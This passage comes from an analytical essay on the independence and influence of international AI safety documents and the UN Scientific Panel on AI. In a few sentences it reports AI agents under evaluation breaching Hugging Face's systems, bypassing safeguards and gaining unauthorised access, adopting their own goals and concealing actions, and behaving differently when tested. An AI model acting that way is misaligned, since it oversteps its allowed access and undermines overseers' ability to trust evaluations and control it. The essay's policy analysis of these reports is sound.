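The argument for IDAIS is almost the reverse: if no government asked for a statement, none can shape it, and the scientists are free to write what they believe.

IDAIS has no commissioning government, and no official can order a change to its statements, but it could still depend on donors, hosts and its members' employers. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Beijing statement, an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice, and many of the Chinese signatories work at public universities. These ties don't show that anyone softened a demand, and the Beijing red lines would have been costly for developers. Still, readers can infer little about other pressures from the absence of a government request.

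Scientists who want officials to read their statements also have a reason to avoid wording that officials would dismiss, even if no one asks them to. Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the IDAIS conveners, said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference for policy.

Scientists can work independently on a report that governments commission. The 2024 procedures state in writing that Bengio controls the wording, while IDAIS has published no equivalent protection for its authors. Independence depends on who can change a text, who can punish its authors and whether outsiders can see their interests, none of which can be inferred from who called the meeting.

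### The UN panel as a test of a stronger mandate

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the mandate that the Report lacks. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025 and specified its task and audience. According to the United Nations, the panel must produce an annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states. It may also update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

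The process for choosing members was more open than for any of the three documents. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, the Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality. Members serve in a personal capacity, and their findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

That last rule was a political choice. Oweke, who had earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that these countries wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting resolution did not specify how the panel should make its rules, so the panel's members had to write their own. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states makes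 the rules.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A week later, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel had not published its members' declarations of interest. The report lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives neither the amounts nor any conditions. They also thought the report smoothed over disagreement by noting only that "no member endorses every point". The panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, but uses much evidence from developers.

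Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. They have their own connections to the subject. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and their publisher has received Omidyar money. The complaint about interests is still strong, because by Oweke's count four of the panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. Morse and colleagues had proposed barring people with direct industry ties from the expert committee.

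The UN says members must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but they can disclose an interest to the UN without the public ever seeing it. Not all other bodies publish full declarations either. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of declarations, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. The UN panel could adopt either system without giving governments any power over its findings.

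The panel's first thematic brief assessed how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. A panel controlled by industry would be unlikely to have published this. Still, because the brief judges one AI company, readers should be able to check which panel members have a stake in that company or its rivals.

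On this evidence, a stronger mandate brings more open selection, a definite audience and a duty to report regularly. It doesn't oblige any government to act, and it doesn't by itself reveal the authors' interests. The General Assembly could change the panel's terms with another resolution, which makes the panel more accountable than the Report. But the panel is accountable mainly for doing its job, and much less for its conclusions.

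### The same people in different rooms

The four founders of IDAIS are only the most prominent of the people who link the three documents.

| | The Report | IDAIS | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Convener | Committee, 2025 and 2026 |
| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser | Convener | Committee, 2025 and 2026 |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Senior adviser | Convener | Committee, 2025 and 2026 |
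| Andrew Yao | Senior adviser | Convener | Committee, 2026 |
| Dawn Song | Senior adviser, 2024 and 2025 | Signatory | Committee, 2025 and 2026 |
| Yi Zeng | China's nominee, 2024 and 2025 | Signatory | Contributor, 2025 |
| Benjamin Prud'homme | Secretariat | Signatory | Contributor, 2025 |
| Sören Mindermann | Scientific lead, 2024 and 2025 | – | Writing coordinator, 2025; lead writer, 2026 |
| Stephen Casper | Writer | – | Writing coordinator, 2025; lead writer, 2026 |

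The overlap extends to the UN, whose panel Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates that panel's secretariat, was also the UN's nominee to the Report's panel in 2024 and 2025.

Few people have both the technical standing and the patience for international drafting, so it is natural that organisers drew on some of the same people. But this overlap limits what a reader can infer when the documents agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful group endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. One endorsement then triples the odds that a claim is true. Three independent endorsements multiply the odds by 27, but if two of the groups merely repeat the third, the odds only triple.

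The actual documents fall between these extremes. They share people and sources, and the risk assessment chapters in both editions of the Singapore Consensus refer to the corresponding chapter of the Report. But more than 100 participants could object to each Singapore draft, and many of them had no part in the Report. Their assent is some evidence that people outside Bengio's circle share the Report's picture of the field, though weaker evidence than if they had started from scratch.

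The UN panel comes closer to a separate check, because its 40 members come from 37 countries and most were chosen through a different selection process. According to Mila, one of the panel's central findings is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, a concern that the Singapore Consensus shares. The separation is still incomplete, since members of the Mila community contributed to the panel's preliminary report. Tucker and colleagues observe that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it chose and ranked its topics, so that readers can tell whether the emphasis reflects considered judgment or simply who took part.

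## How summits, governments and critics have responded

All three documents were meant for governments to use. Responses to them fall into four grades, from weakest to strongest: someone presents the document at an event, an official text names it, a government gives it as a reason for a decision, or the document changes the decision. Most responses so far have reached only the first two grades. These are poor evidence of greater influence, because officials sit through many presentations and the drafters of communiqués often name a report out of courtesy.

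### What the summit texts name

The Report received its strongest support at its first summit, in Seoul in May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces the texts that governments agreed there. In one, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union said they intended to draw on the Report and similar assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate".

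No other summit text has made as strong a commitment to any of the three documents. But the leaders promised to use the Report as a reason for later decisions when the interim version was only four days old, and the words "where appropriate" let each government choose when to keep that promise.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU met the next day, noted the interim version and resolved to "advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk". More editions followed, so governments' clearest decision in response to the Report has been to continue it. The ministers also hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready before the next summit, in Paris.

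The Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (February 2025) mentions neither thresholds nor the Report, whose first full edition had appeared twelve days before the summit opened. It praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits and reaffirms the plan for a UN scientific panel. According to Transformer's *Leaked*, a draft dated 30 January, the day after the Report came out, barely mentioned AI risks. The omission of the Report looks more like a choice of agenda than an oversight. Although the drafters may have had little time to read it, France knew it was coming, since the French minister was among those in Seoul who looked forward to receiving it before Paris. Neither the UK, which had commissioned the Report, nor the United States signed the statement.

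A year later, the New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) also left out the Report. India's minister had written a foreword to the Report's 2026 edition, but that did not commit the summit to anything. The Declaration does name at least nine charters, platforms, playbooks and similar projects, most of them on access to AI, skills and energy. On security, it recognises "industry-led voluntary measures".

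Two more texts appeared in the autumn of 2026, after AI systems had broken into real computer networks. Leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They refer to warnings from "leading scientists and executives" without naming any. Singapore's prime minister signed, though the call doesn't mention the Singapore Consensus. The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Its full text (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) lists the work it builds on, including the G7's Hiroshima process, the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul, and the September call, but doesn't list any of the three expert documents.

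| Text | Which of the three it names | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul leaders' statement, May 2024 | The Report | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | The Report | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | None | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | None | No | No | No |
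| Paris Call, November 2026 | None | No | Yes | No |

*The last three columns show whether each country was among the original signatories or endorsers.*

One possible explanation is that the UN panel has taken the Report's place. The Paris summit statement names the planned panel, and an action plan from China's World AI Conference in July 2025 urged its early launch. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions none of the three documents in its account of the summit. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that the UN panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

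This explanation fits the two other texts of that autumn less well, though they don't name the UN panel either. They cite political commitments and meetings, and perhaps their drafters saw no need to cite any scientific reviews.

### The American refusal

The United States supported the Report at Bletchley and Seoul and had a nominee on the panel for the 2025 edition. In February 2026 it declined to back the second full edition. Bengio confirmed this, saying that American officials had given feedback on earlier versions but would not endorse the final one. He said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better."

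Because no government approves the Report's text, the United States' refusal to back it shortened the list of backers but did not change the findings. The United States may even have improved or softened some passages through its comments while avoiding association with the result.

The US motive is unknown. The Commerce Department, whose official had sat on the panel, did not respond to press questions. Officials may have disliked something in the text, or they may have been pulling out of international commitments in general, as the country had just done with the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. About two weeks later, however, the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration together with China and the UK, so it was not refusing every international text on AI. The Declaration committed its endorsers to little, since it describes most of its projects as voluntary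 and promises to respect national sovereignty.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, notes that American laboratories have a clear lead in advanced models. The refusal by the United States matters mainly because its government has the most direct power over those laboratories.

### How other governments have used the Report

The same think tank sorts the risks of frontier AI into the Report's three categories: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Australia's government also uses them on its web page about the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues. This shared vocabulary is a modest effect of the Report, and it helps officials compare their policies. The Australian page adds that the Report highlights a need for "appropriate risk management practices", which is close to reading it as advice, but the page doesn't mention any Australian decision based on the Report.

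Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, discussed the findings with Bengio at a panel on 20 February 2026. Her ministry published her side of the conversation as *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). In response to Bengio's point about AI-generated images that target women and children, she described a new law that obliges online services to remove harmful content once someone notifies them of it. She was using the Report to explain a law that Singapore had passed the year before, and she didn't say that the 2025 edition had anything to do with it.

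Governments probably use expert reports this way quite often, and it has some value, because a minister may find it easier to defend a law when an international panel describes the same problem. But it doesn't show that the report changed a decision, which would require some sign that the government had planned to do something else.

### Singapore's list and its funders

The best official response to the Singapore Consensus came within three weeks of its publication. On 28 May 2025, ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations met behind closed doors in Singapore. The *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, records that the participants acknowledged the Consensus as "an important document to drive future global conversations". They also stressed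 the need for government-funded joint research by industry and universities.

Teo chaired that meeting and issued the summary, so the praise comes from the government that hosted the Consensus. The other participants presumably didn't object, but the summary doesn't name them and records no promise to adopt or fund the priorities.

A list of research priorities can be judged by whether it changes what gets funded. At the February 2026 panel, Teo said that Singapore had made commitments to research under its national AI plan and that responsible AI was one of its interests. She did not say that the Consensus had guided which projects it chose. The funding offers she welcomed that May are more promising because they were for research on the list. The Consensus will have changed funding decisions if those funders follow through and would otherwise have spent the money elsewhere.

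*Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's website, calls the Consensus "a significant international milestone". This endorsement is also weaker than it looks, because the article is by staff of IMDA, which helped write the Consensus, and a disclaimer says the opinions are theirs and not necessarily the OECD's.

### IDAIS and the officials it met

IDAIS has had access to more senior officials than its private status might suggest. In Beijing in March 2024, for example, senior Chinese officials welcomed the red lines. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), says the scientists also met company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the developer 01.ai. It does not name the officials or report any decision.

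The meetings around the Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 are harder to assess. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed the Shanghai statement, met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, the city's Communist Party secretary and a Politburo member. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), he probably raised frontier risks such as loss of control, but the official accounts don't specify which risks were discussed. Concordia AI is not a detached observer, since its chief executive also signed the statement. It is also unclear whether Hinton presented the statement to either official.

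The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, makes the boldest claim for IDAIS's influence. Its *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements as examples of track-two work that has "informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". But the ITU doesn't identify any of these negotiations, and the source it cites is a paper on promising topics for US-China dialogue. Ya-Qin Zhang's remark that many governments had used IDAIS statements as a reference has the same weakness, and he is also one of the IDAIS conveners.

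AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, lists the Beijing statement by IDAIS as "enacted", which could mislead readers into thinking that a state adopted the red lines. The entry attributes the enactment to "a multinational initiative or organization" and dates both the proposal and the enactment to 11 March 2024, the day the meeting ended. The statement was an agreement among the scientists, and no legislature was involved.

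Some later texts do resemble what IDAIS asked for:

- In Seoul, two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers listed among severe risks "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". The first Beijing red line is very similar.
- Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a risk framework in July 2025 with red lines and early-warning indicators, a pairing that the Venice statement had proposed.
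- The Call for Control asks UN member states to explore an institution that could verify compliance and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds.
- President Emmanuel Macron argued in November 2026 that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Beijing signatories had wanted market access to depend on meeting global safety standards.

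These parallels suggest that IDAIS had some influence, but they could have other explanations. Safety researchers were already testing models for autonomous replication in 2023, so the Seoul ministers could have taken the idea from many places. The director of Shanghai AI Lab proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024, after the Beijing meeting but before the one in Venice. People may also carry ideas from one text to another without citing anything, and scientists from the laboratory signed the Shanghai statement. IDAIS has probably helped make such proposals respectable, but showing more than that would require testimony from the officials who drafted these texts.

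### Is the Report too alarming, too cautious or too narrow?

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the panel, thought the interim version was too negative. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, is much harsher about their warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence, which he has called "complete B.S." He was criticizing the two men's public statements, however, and much of the Report doesn't depend on whether those warnings are right. For example, the 2026 edition reports strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI in cyber operations. It also reports that AI systems match or outperform experts on tests of troubleshooting virology experiments.

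The Report also notes "a high degree of convergence" among its contributors on the core findings, though a sceptic could object that they were not a random sample of the field. A better response to the sceptic is that, by September 2026, the leaders who signed the Call for Control were stating as fact that AI systems had bypassed safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

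The case that the Report understates risk is stronger, and Bengio has supplied part of it himself. He said in February 2026 that some models behave differently when someone is testing them, which can "significantly hamper our ability to correctly estimate risks". If models look safer or less capable in tests than they are in use, a review of published test results will tend to underestimate risk. The yearly schedule also makes the evidence older. In response, the Report issued two shorter updates between the first and second full editions, which reduce the delay but don't make the tests more reliable.

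The complaint that the Report is too narrow comes mostly from people with more immediate worries. Teo warned at the February panel that Southeast Asian governments could lose interest if discussions of safety felt "too theoretical", though she did not direct this at the Report. Her colleagues were upset about harmful AI-generated images and wanted to know whether watermarks would work. The Report covers harmful AI-generated content but no longer covers bias and privacy. Bengio replies that a narrower Report complements other work, and the UN panel has since begun to fill part of the gap. In November 2026 it published a brief on countries' capacity to test AI, noting that models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

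### Self-selection and vague agreement

Nobody elected the IDAIS signatories or appointed them to speak for a country. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the November summit that small states often get no chance to give their views on "the rules that affect them". Guterres argued there that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because the whole world is represented in it. He noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Neither was talking about IDAIS, but their point about representation applies especially to it.

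The best defence is that scientists don't need to be elected to warn of a danger. The ITU adds that track-two dialogues have included technical experts from institutions in both richer and poorer countries. These arguments are convincing when scientists describe what AI systems can do, but less so when they propose making a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit, because such a rule would bind many countries that had no participants in the talks.

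More people could comment on the Singapore Consensus, but what they agreed to is too general to bind anyone. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who contributed to it, defended it in an interview with Davies in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*. He said Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" and Singapore had corrected it. He added that companies could share their safety concerns without giving away their "secret sauce". That helps explain why they attended, but it also shows how little the agreement required of them.

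Singapore's officials reply in the OECD article that the document gives countries a common language and is a starting point, to be revised as feedback arrives. That is fair, since researchers have to agree on the open questions before they can divide up the work. Tegmark had hoped that by the time of the Indian summit governments would treat AI like biotechnology, with national safety standards and compulsory trials, but the New Delhi Declaration contains neither.

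### The objection to global governance as such

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. This is a direct rejection of the IDAIS programme of international audits and verification. It matters much less for the Singapore Consensus, which calls for research that any country could fund alone.

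The Report doesn't govern or recommend anything, as its defenders can point out, but the leaders in Seoul, including the American leader, said they would use it to "guide and align" their policies. A government that no longer wants its policies aligned with anyone else's has a coherent reason to keep its name off the Report, even if it accepts every finding.

Smaller countries see the matter differently because they buy AI systems they can't build. Teo said a country that tried to keep AI entirely within its own borders would get a false sense of security and fall further behind. She endorsed Bengio's wish for a world in which every country is "at the table, not on the menu". The American alternative so far is an agreement signed in September 2026 by a number of top executives whom President Trump brought together. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*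 (2026) describes it as mainly self-regulation. The agreement may restrain the companies, but it gives governments elsewhere no way to check whether it has.
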